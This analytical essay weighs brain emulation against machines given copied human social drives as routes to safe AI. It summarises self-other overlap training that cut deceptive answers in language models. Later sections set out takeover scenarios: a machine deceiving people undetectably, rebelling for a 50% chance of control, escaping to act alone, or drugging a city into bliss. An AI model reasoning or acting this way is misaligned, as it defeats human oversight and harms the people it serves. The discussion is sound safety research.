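Yi Zeng's research group takes more of its design from the brain. In 2022 Feng, Zeng and Lu applied a brain-inspired model of affective empathy, the sharing of another's feelings, to an altruistic rescue task. The group later proposed moral agents based on similar mechanisms. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines altruism with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. But brain-inspired parts don't give an agent a human drive. Nobody has identified the human circuit for compassion, so the agents' reason to rescue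 others has to come from their designers' theory of empathy.

### Language models trained to treat others like themselves

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained language models to process statements about themselves and about others more similarly, without adding a reward for helping. They were inspired by research that found that the brain's responses to one's own pain and distress overlap more with its responses to other people's in extreme altruists, and less in people with psychopathic traits.

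Their main test is a story in which the model wants to steal an expensive object that a burglar called Bob also wants. Bob asks which of two rooms it is in. If the model sends him to the room with a cheap object, the researchers count this as deception. For training, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether "you" or "Bob" planned the theft and needed help choosing a room. They then adjusted the model so that its internal activity differed less between the two prompts.

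They repeated the training five times for each model and tested each trained version on 250 examples. Simply asking the models to be honest made almost no difference.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The abstract of a workshop version reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral, so the starting rate isn't very stable. The effect also carried over unevenly to other stories. In one about a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. All three models could still usually identify where Bob believed an object was, which suggests that they had not simply lost the distinction between themselves and him.

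The test has a weakness, though, because a model choosing a room for itself would pick the one with the expensive object. If training makes it answer for Bob as it would for itself, it will send him to that room, and the researchers will count the answer as honest. A better test would have Bob ask for the cheap object while the model would still choose the expensive one for itself. A model that was only answering as it would for itself would then send Bob to the wrong room.

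The researchers also tried the method on agents in a simple chasing game. One agent knew where the real goal was and earned extra reward for luring another into a trap. After overlap training, the first agent moved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it could still earn the extra reward. The researchers applied overlap training throughout this phase, so the result doesn't show whether the change would last without it. Byrnes would expect a learner to separate itself from others again if treating them alike brought no reward.

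*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method for relying mainly on intuition and on researchers correctly identifying which activity represents the self and which represents others. Engineers would face the same labelling problem with feelings. The method also tests honesty rather than compassion, and includes nothing like a human social drive. On Byrnes's account, people use the same concepts for their own pain and someone else's, whether they pity that person or enjoy watching them suffer.

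## What upbringing adds and what one person's history brings

Even with every drive correctly installed, a machine would start out knowing nobody. An emulation would start with the memories and feelings of the person it copied. If that person were a 60-year-old nurse, it would remember her patients, love her daughter, distrust her brother-in-law and fear dogs because one bit her when she was six.

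| Part of her history | What a machine with only the drives loses | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Memories and skills | Knowing when a patient wants company and when they want to be left alone | Private or painful memories that she may not want anyone to run on a computer |
| Loyalties | People it already cares about | Favouring her family, employer or country over everyone else |
| Prejudices | Perhaps some well-founded caution | Contempt for groups she learned to look down on |
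| Injuries | Sympathy that comes from having suffered the same thing | Lasting fear, grief or resentment |
| Observed character | Decades of evidence about how she behaves | Misplaced trust in a reputation she earned under other conditions |

Injuries may seem worth losing, but Carrillo's rats showed much distress at another rat's shocks only after receiving shocks themselves.

The loss of an observed character is probably the most serious. Colleagues have seen what the nurse does when she is exhausted, when a patient insults her and when somebody leaves the medicine cupboard unlocked. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions Eth's suggestion of emulating particularly moral people, which depends on people having such records. It also warns that an emulation may be less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities will differ. For example, nobody has seen what the nurse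 would do if she could make a thousand copies of herself. Developers could test both an emulation and a new learning system in staged situations, but only the emulation would also come with evidence of how the person behaved in real ones.

### What twins and adopted children show

The more adult concern for others comes from experience rather than drives, the more the missing history matters. Twin studies attribute the differences between people to genes, the shared environment and the non-shared environment. The shared environment is whatever else makes children from the same home more alike, and the non-shared environment is everything that remains, including luck, illness and measurement error.

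Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The prosocial personality and its facets*, asked the mothers of 183 pairs of 7-year-old Israeli twins about behaviour such as comforting a crying child. Children who scored high on one of five kinds of helpful or caring behaviour tended to score high on the others. Genes explained 69% of the variation in this general tendency, and the shared environment explained none. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, used mothers' ratings of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged 2 to 9. They attributed 55% of the variation to genes and the rest to the non-shared environment.

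The simplest version of the calculation uses two correlations, one measuring how alike identical twins are and the other how alike fraternal twins are:

genes = 2 × (identical − fraternal)

shared environment = 2 × fraternal − identical

For kindness, which in the Israeli study meant a positive outlook on other people, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.60. By the formulas, genes account for 42% of the variation and the shared environment for 39%. The study's fuller model gave 47% and 35%. Kindness was the only one of the five for which the home seemed to matter.

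For empathic concern, the correlations were 0.78 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, so the formulas attribute 116% of the variation to genes and −38% to the home, which is impossible. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes explains that genes acting in combination can produce such results. Fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary, but only about a quarter of the pairs of such genes, so they may be much less alike than the simple formula assumes. Mothers may also exaggerate the contrast between fraternal twins. The researchers' model attributed 76% of the variation to genes and none to the home, but these figures are less certain than they look.

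Estimates of genetic and environmental influence also depend on who does the measuring. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* notes that parents' reports at age 7 give a heritability of 60% to 69%, while an experimental task with children aged 7 to 9 found no significant influence of genes or of the shared environment. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge* describes a meta-analysis of twin studies of empathy that attributed 35% of the variation to genes and almost none to the shared environment.

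Callous-unemotional traits, which include feeling little guilt and caring little about others' feelings, are at the other extreme. Reviews cited in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* attribute between 36% and 78% of the variation in these traits among children and young people to genes. Few of the twin studies find even a small contribution from the shared environment.

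The home may matter more for recognising feelings than for caring about them. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children’s Emotion Recognition*, tested how well 344 twins from the same Israeli project recognised emotions in faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, which suggests that genes had little to do with the differences between children. This fits quite well with Byrnes's view that people learn to read feelings, while inborn circuits determine whether those feelings matter to them. But the sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a modest genetic effect.

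Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly, because adopted children get them from different families. The review *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes a study of 18,070 Swedish adoptees. Adoptees had about 1.5 times the odds of a conviction if biological relatives they had never lived with had committed crimes, and 1.3 to 1.4 times the odds if adoptive relatives had. Upbringing therefore seems to matter nearly as much as genes for this outcome. A conviction is a poor measure of callousness, though, because it also depends on things like friends, drugs and the local police.

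*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a study of callousness in 561 adopted children. Fearlessness in a biological mother predicted callous behaviour in her child at 27 months, even though another family was raising the child. This risk was smaller when the adoptive mother's parenting was very positive. Warmth may protect a child who was born fearless, but a mother may also find it easier to be warm towards a toddler who responds to her. Byrnes objects to a similar claim about harsh parenting on the grounds that parents react to the child they have. Behaviour at 27 months also reveals little about the adult.

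### Why a small effect of the home can mislead

Byrnes accepts that the shared environment explains almost none of the variation in adult personality. Adopted siblings who grow up together end up little more alike than strangers. Parents may treat two children in the same home very differently, and any effect of this would count as non-shared. But Byrnes cites a review of studies that measured differences in treatment by parents, siblings and teachers, and the review found no effect distinguishable from zero.

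Nearly everyone in these studies had both human drives and a family, so the figures can't show what happens to someone who lacks either one, or whether a machine could do without a childhood. Suppose that an adult's concern for others equals the strength of their drives multiplied by the quality of the care they received as a child. The numbers below are invented.

| Care in childhood | Weak drives (0.5) | Strong drives (1.0) |
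|---|---|---|
| Very good home (1.0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary home (0.9) | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Severe neglect (0.2) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A neglected child with strong drives ends up less caring than a child with weak drives and an ordinary home. A researcher who studied only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that drives matter enormously and homes hardly at all. Byrnes likewise limits the rule that parents have little lasting effect to fairly common middle-class childhoods. He excludes extreme neglect, grinding poverty and anything new, which would include an artificial childhood.

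He also lists traits that the home strongly affects even in ordinary families, including religious affiliation and the political party people identify with, although the home seems to have little effect on whether they lean left or right. The nurse's loyalties are therefore probably among the traits that depend most on her history. A machine with her drives might develop a temperament like hers but be loyal to a completely different group.

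### Children with human drives and almost no care

Children raised in Romanian orphanages are the nearest human case to a learner with human drives and no normal childhood. After the dictatorship fell in 1989, visitors found very large numbers of children in institutions where a few staff looked after many infants and rarely played with or comforted them.

Michael Rutter, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and their colleagues followed 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romania. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution developed about as well as children adopted within Britain. Many of those who had stayed longer had problems that lasted into adulthood, including inattention, difficulties resembling autism, and a readiness to approach strangers and go off with them. About a fifth of the children who had stayed longer had no such problems at any age the researchers checked.

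The children who went off with strangers were still interested in people, but they seem to have lacked a sense of whom to trust, which most children develop with a few familiar carers. On Byrnes's account, the inborn pull towards people might have been working while the learned part of the friend-or-enemy setting had little to learn from. This is conjecture, but it suggests that a machine with good drives and a poor upbringing might be friendly to anyone, including people who wanted to misuse it.

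Children adopted early might have done better because adoptive parents chose the healthiest ones. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, avoided this problem by assigning children at random. Of 136 children aged about 6 to 31 months in institutions in Bucharest, half went to foster families that the project recruited and supported, and half continued with the usual care. At three and a half, about half of the foster children were securely attached to their carer, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others and about two thirds of children who had always lived with their families.

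Kathryn Humphreys and other members of the project measured callous-unemotional traits when the children were about 12. Children from institutions had more of these traits than children who had never lived in one, although the difference was not significant among girls. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer than boys assigned to the usual care. Among the foster boys, those whose carers had responded more to their distress had fewer of these traits, but the carers' general warmth made no detectable difference.

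This is the best evidence that experience affects concern for others, because chance decided which children got a family. Many children in the usual-care group also moved to families later, so the comparison may understate the benefit. The finding about distress is weaker, since boys were not randomly assigned to responsive carers, and those who were easier to comfort may have led their carers to comfort them more. Neither finding shows that a machine needs a carer. Institutions deprived children of play, conversation and sometimes adequate food as well as comfort, and a growing brain may depend on some of these in ways that an artificial learner would not. But designers who gave a machine drives and no childhood could not assume that the drives would develop normally.

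### Animals with a human childhood and other drives

A wolf raised by hand gets human care but lacks a dog's inborn dispositions, which is the reverse of the orphanage case. Byrnes points out that people who raise wolves or chimpanzees as family members are sometimes badly injured.

Experiments on young wolves have given conflicting results. In 2005 József Topál and colleagues in Budapest reported tests of hand-raised wolf and dog pups. At 16 weeks, the dogs behaved differently towards their carer and a stranger, much as an attached infant does, and the wolves did not. But in 2022 Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues in Stockholm tested 10 wolves and 12 dogs at 23 weeks, after raising both in the same way, and the wolves distinguished between the familiar person and the stranger as clearly as the dogs did. Attachment to a particular person may therefore need less special preparation than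 the first result suggested, though it does not make a wolf safe around that person's children.

The fox experiment in Novosibirsk changed the foxes' inborn dispositions and kept their upbringing much the same. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and later Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes from fur farms, choosing parents by how calmly they reacted to people. They limited the foxes' contact with people so that training would not explain the results. Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of the pups in the tenth generation were in the tamest class, meaning they whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The figure was 35% by the twentieth generation and 70% to 80% by the time she wrote. The team also moved embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, and the pups tended to behave like their genetic parents.

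Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the usual account of this work in 2020. They traced the foxes to farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had been selecting animals since the late 19th century. They also showed that white patches, which many people attributed to the selection for tameness, had appeared there long before Belyaev's experiment. Their criticism undermines the claim that breeding for tameness produces a whole set of changes in appearance. It weakens the result about behaviour much less, although Belyaev probably didn't start with wild animals and may have had a head start.

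The fox-breeding experiment suggests that fairly small inborn changes can greatly change how an animal responds to the same treatment. That supports building in drives before working on upbringing. But the breeders selected foxes that were less afraid and less aggressive, and nobody has shown that a tame fox cares how its keeper feels. A machine could pass a similar test by seeking human company and never attacking anyone, whether or not it cared how people felt.

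### The argument over a loving family

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the common suggestion that giving an AI kind parents would make it kind. The title refers to a science-fiction captain who pulls a control lever off an alien ship and expects it to work on his own ship. In the analogy, loving parents are the lever, and the machinery that responds to them is in the child.

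Yudkowsky bases the argument on a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything required to grow the coat, plus a way to detect cold and trigger the growth. An observer who sees only the cold and then the coat may attribute the coat to the weather. Similarly, a child who responds to kindness with kindness needs more inborn machinery than one who is kind whatever happens. So if programmers don't know how to write unconditional kindness, they certainly can't write kindness that depends on a good upbringing. A system built to maximise paperclips would still do so however lovingly it was raised.

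The argument is convincing against raising a machine with arbitrary motives, and the wolves give it some support, but it is weaker against copying human drives. Unconditional kindness may be simpler to program, but nobody has an example of it to study, whereas conditional kindness can be studied in humans from birth. Yudkowsky considers the reply that programmers could build in the human responses, and objects that these are sloppy and depend on the conditions they evolved in. He adds that they include returning hatred for hatred, so a faithful copy that had a bad childhood might come to resent its makers.

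Byrnes suggests keeping the friend setting always positive. The machine would then sympathise even with people who treated it badly, so its kindness would depend less on having kind parents. It would also be less like a human child, so evidence from human families would be a poorer guide to how it would turn out.

Jilk and his co-authors avoid Yudkowsky's main objection because they would install basic social drives first and then raise the system in a loving family. In a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, Jilk argues that parents and psychologists know a great deal about how children develop, while nobody has comparable experience with an entirely alien mind. He admits that the system's makers could not know its adult goals and could at best hope that it would want to preserve humanity as the source of its culture. A commenter asked why the system would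 respond to its upbringing like a well-behaved child. The essay doesn't explain this, and Byrnes replied that researchers must first work out the drives.

Seth Herd, one of Jilk's co-authors on the 2017 paper, has since become more doubtful. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its optimistic conclusions, which he says he only half accepted at the time. His two reasons, given in the comments, are that the human drives are hard to work out, so a machine probably won't have them, and that people with those drives behave well largely because of their society, which a machine would not share.

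### Why the nursery may not last

Byrnes thinks raising a machine in a loving family would probably work if it already had the right drives, though he calls this speculation and doubts that it is necessary or practical. His main reservation is that the machine would keep learning throughout its working life, which is called continual learning. Programmers would choose its childhood, but it would then spend far longer in a world outside their control. Similarly, parents often shape a child's behaviour at home, only for the child to grow up, move to a distant city and settle into habits that suit them better.

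As a starting point, he would therefore mostly ignore the childhood and expect the machine's eventual character to depend on its reward function and on what the real world is like. In *Heritability*, he distinguishes ideas everyone discovers from ideas somebody has to be shown. By adulthood, a person has had about 200,000 hours of experience and has certainly tried being dishonest, and they keep doing it if they find it rewarding on balance. But they may never find out that they would have loved needlework. If machines are similar, hiding every example of lying from a young one would achieve little, because it would think of lying by itself, but showing it an unusual way of settling a dispute might have a lasting effect.

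Byrnes then qualifies his starting point, noting that people from very different cultures keep different ideas about what makes a good life, perhaps because nobody lives long enough to try all the alternatives. A machine may also take irreversible actions before later experience has corrected what it learned during its upbringing. And because code is easier to change than a brain, it could make its early values permanent. Upbringing would then matter more for a machine than for a person, and mistakes in it could become impossible to correct.

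### Designing an artificial childhood

Raising a learning system in a family would also be slow. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times faster than a person, though he stresses that the figure could be much lower or higher. At that speed it would get through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing also included 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversation would take 30 weeks. Ten copies could cut this to three weeks by each talking to a different person and then pooling what they had learned. A rival that skipped the conversation would still finish first, and developers may have to repeat the process many times before it works.

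For this reason, Byrnes would have the machine learn mostly from video and less from live conversation. He thinks Western parents overestimate how much children learn from deliberate teaching, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that such teaching is rare in most societies and that children learn mainly by watching. Besides choosing whose approval counts, designers could label the characters in the videos to mark which ones the machine should imitate, a kind of control that parents don't have over teenagers.

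The Bucharest results are a reason for caution about relying on video. If carers made boys less callous by responding to their distress, video can't replace this, because the people in a recording don't respond to the viewer. Byrnes could answer that children need comforting for reasons that don't apply to a machine with a fixed friend setting. Developers could test this by raising two machines with identical drives, one on video alone and the other on video with a responsive carer, and comparing how they treat strangers in trouble.

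Researchers have only begun to design such childhoods. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* proposes a developmental process in which a robot acquires different kinds of helpful behaviour over time. In its simulations, an agent used what it learned from one helpful behaviour in another, though this is only a very small part of growing up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* describes a harder task that human carers manage, which is to pass on the values of earlier generations while giving children a protected place to invent new ones. Designers would have to decide how much invention to allow, because too little might make a machine cope badly with new circumstances and too much might lead it to abandon what they had taught it.

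Whatever the designers decide, the machine will have a history, which can bring back many of the problems it avoided by not being an emulation. If it learns from online videos, it may pick up their prejudices. If it seeks the approval of a few people at one company, it may become loyal to that company. If designers let it suffer so that it can recognise suffering, it may be left with injuries too. At least the nurse was shaped by many people with different aims, none of whom was designing her for a purpose.

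Every copy of the machine would also start with the same history. Suppose that one upbringing in 20 produces a dangerous adult and that nobody can tell which. Among 100 machines raised separately, about 5 would be dangerous, and the other 95 could help stop them. If developers raised one machine and made 100 copies, there would be a 95% chance that none was dangerous and a 5% chance that all were. Human groups have some protection against this because their members grew up differently, and a commenter on Jilk's essay notes that a team of people can stop any one member from seizing power. Copies of a single emulation would have the same weakness, but engineers could scan several people who had already lived different lives. To get similar variety from machines that start with only the drives, developers would have to pay to raise many of them separately and make their upbringings differ in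 ways that matter.

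## Whether copied drives keep the advantage claimed for emulation

Developers who had raised a machine with copied drives would still need a reason to trust it. Byrnes describes two arguments they might use. The easy argument is that the machine is like a human in every respect, so it will behave as people do. The hard argument relies on a theory of how drives and experiences combine to produce adult values, and nobody has written that theory yet. Byrnes hopes that inspecting and testing the machine would provide further evidence, but doubts this would be enough without one of the two arguments.

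Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an emulation of the nurse would falsify a record to hide a mistake. Its managers could look at what she and other nurses have done in that position. For a machine with copied drives, they would need to know how its desire for approval, its permanently positive friend setting and its years of watching videos together affect its honesty.

### How long the easy argument lasts

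The easy argument works only if the emulation is accurate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo from 2026, says that researchers understand fairly well how neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, but not how they change over hours and days. An emulation without those changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't learn. One that got them slightly wrong might resemble a person on long-term medication, with altered emotions and personality. As evidence, the memo notes that antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a small variation in one enzyme affect how people think or feel.

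An error of this kind would be easy to miss. If it reduced the emulated nurse's patience by 1% a day, an interview on the first day would reveal nothing, but after 100 days she would have only 37% of her patience left.

With copied drives, developers can't use the easy argument even on the first day, because the machine would differ from people in its body, upbringing and drives. If it is also more intelligent than people, developers won't know whether the added intelligence changes its motives. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who as far as he can tell was a thoroughly good person, with the equally brilliant physicist William Shockley, whom he despises. Even if there were a link, he would hesitate to assume that it held far beyond the human range.

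An emulation also leaves the human range once people use the abilities that make it valuable. The memo estimates that one might run up to five times as fast as a person. At that speed, the eight hours the nurse's friends sleep would be 40 hours for her. Her copies could agree among themselves to override the rest of the staff, which no single nurse could do. And if small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, making her much more intelligent by changing her brain model could alter hers far more.

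The memo therefore questions whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an ordinary AI system, which developers can inspect and test more thoroughly. That comparison assumes that developers have put great effort into making the AI system safe, so it is less convincing for a brain-like AGI built in a hurry.

Even a perfect emulation would have human faults. Seth Herd, Jilk's co-author, gives genocide and slavery as examples. He thinks psychopaths help to start such atrocities but don't fully explain them. Many ordinary people persuade themselves that the victims started the conflict or aren't really human, partly to keep seeing themselves as good. Others know better but go along because they fear for their families. Herd also doubts that human drives are enough without human society, and an emulation running alone on a company's computers would lack society's restraints, just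 as a machine with copied drives would.

### Sympathy against people's wishes

A machine guided by sympathy alone might slip an unhappy person a happiness drug, and Byrnes expects a very powerful machine of this kind to go much further. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines it strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips, or killing everyone and filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure. He doesn't consider this the worst possible future, but he wants people to be free to live ordinary or very strange lives.

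This danger comes from the goal the machine develops out of sympathy. Someone who pities one hungry child may come to want an end to hunger everywhere. A machine might similarly come to want as much pleasure in the world as possible.

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward keeps humans from forcing bliss on others by making them proud of respecting other people's preferences. Whether it would restrain a powerful machine may depend on whether the machine loses pride for each act or for each person affected. Suppose the machine gains 1 point for each person it makes artificially blissful and loses 10 points of pride each time it does something people would object to. It wouldn't drug one person, because it would lose 9 points overall. But it would drug the water supply of a city of 100,000, because it would gain 100,000 points and lose only 10, unless it lost pride for every person it drugged.

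People don't usually force one another into artificial bliss, which suggests that the two drives can balance each other. But nobody has ever had the power to do this to a whole city, so people's restraint is weak evidence about how a machine with that power would act. It is equally weak evidence about how an emulated person with that power would act.

### Restraint when nobody can catch the machine

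Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating another worry. The pessimist argues that approval makes people cooperate because they have roughly equal power and can catch and shame one another. A sufficiently capable machine could find ways to deceive people without risk of discovery, and then it would have no reason to hold back. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. They can't expect a cartoon character to catch them, and they have no reason to brainwash it into liking them.

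The pessimist suspects that imagined approval needs occasional reinforcement from real approval, since people often go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee's power wasn't absolute, and one leader can't show what usually happens.

If people need this support, neuroscientists might find the mechanism responsible and engineers might adjust it in a machine. Copying drives would then have an advantage over emulation, which would inherit the weakness. However, the pessimist thinks the need may be unavoidable, because gut reactions that stop updating eventually go wrong too. Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power but don't develop automatically. He relies on his untested plan for attaching pride to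 honesty.

Fear of failure is a poor substitute for pride, because a ruthless machine that fears getting caught will wait for a better plan. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested making machines so risk-averse that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power.

Byrnes replied with an example in which the machine advises people on how to stop a dangerous rival AI that would destroy everyone, including the machine. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of taking over and stopping the rival itself. If it gives honest advice, it survives only if people follow it, so the machine does better by rebelling unless the chance that they will is above 50%. A machine that wants a certain payment also has a reason to give pleasing advice that won't work, because people will pay for it today.

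### Long-term goals against virtues

A machine might also get around the rules it cares about without breaking any of them. For example, it might want both to follow social norms and to have everyone live in artificial bliss. It could then help the norms change slightly each year until people accepted the bliss.

Byrnes's optimist expects a machine that is proud of respecting people to notice this pattern and object to it. The pessimist points out that human cultures have drifted a long way with barely any forethought. The optimist answers that nobody was in charge of those cultures, whereas a single powerful machine could plan ahead. Byrnes used to suspect that this problem was unsolvable in principle, but he now thinks the outcome depends on the balance between the machine's motives.

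The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the same problem for AI systems in general. He wants them to have motives against taking certain actions, rather than goals for how the world should be. An honest system would refuse to lie now even if it knew this would lead it to tell five lies later. He thinks absolute prohibitions would be a mistake, so each motive needs a limited weight. If the weight is too low, the system will break the rule when enough is at stake, and if it is too high, the system will be too cautious to be useful.

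Carlsmith adds that the number of available plans matters. Suppose a machine has 1,000 workable plans for seizing power, and each of three virtues independently rules out 90% of the plans left. On average, one plan remains. If people restrict the machine so that only 10 plans are workable, the average falls to 0.01. Even a machine with perfect human virtues might still find an acceptable way to take over if it had enough plans to choose from.

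An emulation may have an advantage here that comes from its heavy computing needs and has little to do with its character. The memo estimates that running one would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour. Going by these rough figures, which were worked out with help from an AI model, early emulations would probably be too few and too slow to have many options. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need far less computing power, so developers could run many more copies of it.

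### Values that drift or freeze

Developers also have to decide whether a machine's values may change. If they don't fix certain values, such as the belief that torture is wrong, they can't predict what the machine will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do fix them, they rule out moral progress and risk building a machine that fails when its old concepts no longer fit the world. Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma and says both choices seem unacceptable to him.

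He leans towards letting values change, because human societies already let theirs change. In a discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he asks readers to imagine a universe where superintelligent AI is impossible. The present generation would still hand the world to its descendants without knowing what they would do with it. People would try to bring up good descendants, but they wouldn't consider it a failure that they couldn't guarantee the result. He thinks a machine with a good disposition should also count as a success, even if no one can guarantee what it will do.

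The post's author doubts that a good disposition would last. The author thinks research on reward functions is probably safe but does not address the central question of how an intelligent mind keeps its values as it examines and changes itself. Byrnes's comparison with future generations is helpful, but those generations consist of many people who disagree, change slowly and eventually die. One machine, or many copies of it, might change as much before anyone could object.

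Developers could limit an emulation's drift by restarting it from the original scan every morning, but then it would never remember the previous day's work. They could also restart a machine with copied drives from a saved version, with the same loss of memory, so emulation has no special advantage in limiting drift.

### How human a safe machine has to be

If small departures from human motives are disastrous, copied drives are a poor substitute for an emulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a strong case for worrying about such departures in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect today's training methods to produce systems with many strange, tangled motives, including at least one that no amount of resources would fully satisfy. A superintelligent system that pursued such a motive would leave nothing that humans value.

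Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious danger for a system that pursues long-term goals of its own as hard as it can. But he thinks a system that only has to follow instructions and refuse to seize power can have stranger motives and still be safe. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. If the honest AI is safe, the other may be too, provided the two concepts also lead to the same behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, two people can disagree about strange hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy in practice.

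He compares this to recognising cats. Software can label a new photograph correctly even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from a person's. The same difference would matter much more if the software had to create the most catlike image possible. Refusing a forbidden action is closer to labelling a photograph, because the system only has to reject bad options.

This argument helps with only part of Byrnes's proposal. Pride in honesty might work well even if it differs slightly from the human kind, because pride can limit what the machine does. But sympathy produces a long-term wish for people to feel good, and small errors matter most in motives of that kind. Byrnes would start with a machine that studies the dangers of AI and reports to people, which leaves more room for error than one that acts by itself. It would still have to care about the future enough to work on the right problems,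 and if it cared too much, it might escape and act on its own conclusions. He thinks a middle level of concern is possible because some people seem to have it.

Carlsmith also says that strange motives make a system harder to predict, which is a reason to prefer human ones. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people. His argument makes an imperfect copy of human drives less obviously hopeless, but designers would still need the theory that the hard argument requires to know which imperfections are harmless.

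### Whether scanning would be enough

Emulation would be much more attractive if engineers could skip the theory. In the 2023 dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart discuss a plan by the researcher davidad, who thinks unlimited funding might make emulation possible before 2040. He would scan the brain, model what each part of a neuron does and run the resulting model.

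The case for this plan starts from how fast people think. In the time it takes someone to react, chemicals can diffuse across the gaps between neurons but not much further. The rest must therefore be electrical, and in brain tissue electrical differences exist only across cell membranes. So a scan would need to capture the membranes and the connections between neurons, including their proteins, but could ignore most other chemistry. Davidad is about 70% confident that measuring these proteins will be an obstacle. To test the method, researchers could record activity in a small clump of lab-grown human neurons, scan the clump and see whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording.

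This argument applies better to reacting than to learning. Byrnes gives the example of people becoming averse to food that made them ill. The nausea may come hours after the meal, and researchers have found chemical changes in neurons that last three to eight hours and seem to link the meal to the nausea. A model that included only fast electrical signals would miss this. He also points out that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor. Programmers reproduce old games by working out what the circuits do, and he expects engineers will need to understand the brain in the same way.

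If he is right, an emulation also needs an accurate account of the social drives. Engineers who understood the cortex but got the hypothalamus wrong might produce a copy of the nurse that was just as clever but didn't care about anyone.

No existing emulation is close to settling this question. According to the memo, the most advanced model of a whole animal reproduces basic movements of the worm *C. elegans*, but it can't learn and doesn't copy a particular worm. After the release of the male fruit fly map in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and says that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not show a complete path from sensing to moving.

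Copying only the drives avoids having to scan and run one person's entire brain. But it depends on someone else working out how the cortex learns, and Byrnes would rather that happened later, to leave more time for safety research.

### Research that could bring brain-like AGI sooner

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a project will be able to emulate parts of the brain before it can emulate the whole. A company could then use the parts that make people intelligent without waiting for the parts that make them kind. On this argument, emulation research is likely to do harm unless it succeeds completely. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the scan would make this worse, because the result might become more capable without becoming more human.

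Byrnes agrees about projects that aim for a complete emulation, but he defends mapping the brain's wiring and studying its drives. In his view, a map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, and smaller studies have already examined how the cortex is built. Developers also don't need to understand compassion to build AGI, so they are unlikely to discover how it works along the way. He estimates that researchers carefully describe about 10 of the steering subsystem's few thousand groups of neurons each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

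The post's author replies that AI safety researchers have often claimed, with bad results, that their work would speed up AI only slightly. The memo's much less worrying estimate is that investing $100 million in emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. But that figure partly reflects how little neuroscience has contributed to AI so far, and a project close to a working emulation could contribute far more.

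### What each order of arrival implies

*Digital people could make AI safer*, an essay that its author describes as speculation, recommends speeding up emulation so that it arrives before human-level AI. Emulated people could then work on making AI safe. The memo calls this order unlikely. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, with emulation coming only later. It estimates that emulation would take at least six months, and more likely over a year, even with superintelligent help. This is because neurons grown for experiments need time to mature, and researchers would want to practise on mice first, since scanning destroys the brain.

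The table sets out what would follow from different orders, mostly on Byrnes's assumptions.

| What comes first | Emulation | Machine with copied drives |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the cortex learns | Copies may be clever but lack the person's compassion | Nobody can build one yet, and developers may build indifferent machines |
| Understanding of the social drives | Copies are more likely to keep the person's character | Developers can include the drives as soon as they understand learning |
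| Complete scans of human brains | Could arrive at about the same time as brain-like AGI | Researchers can use the scans to look for the drives |
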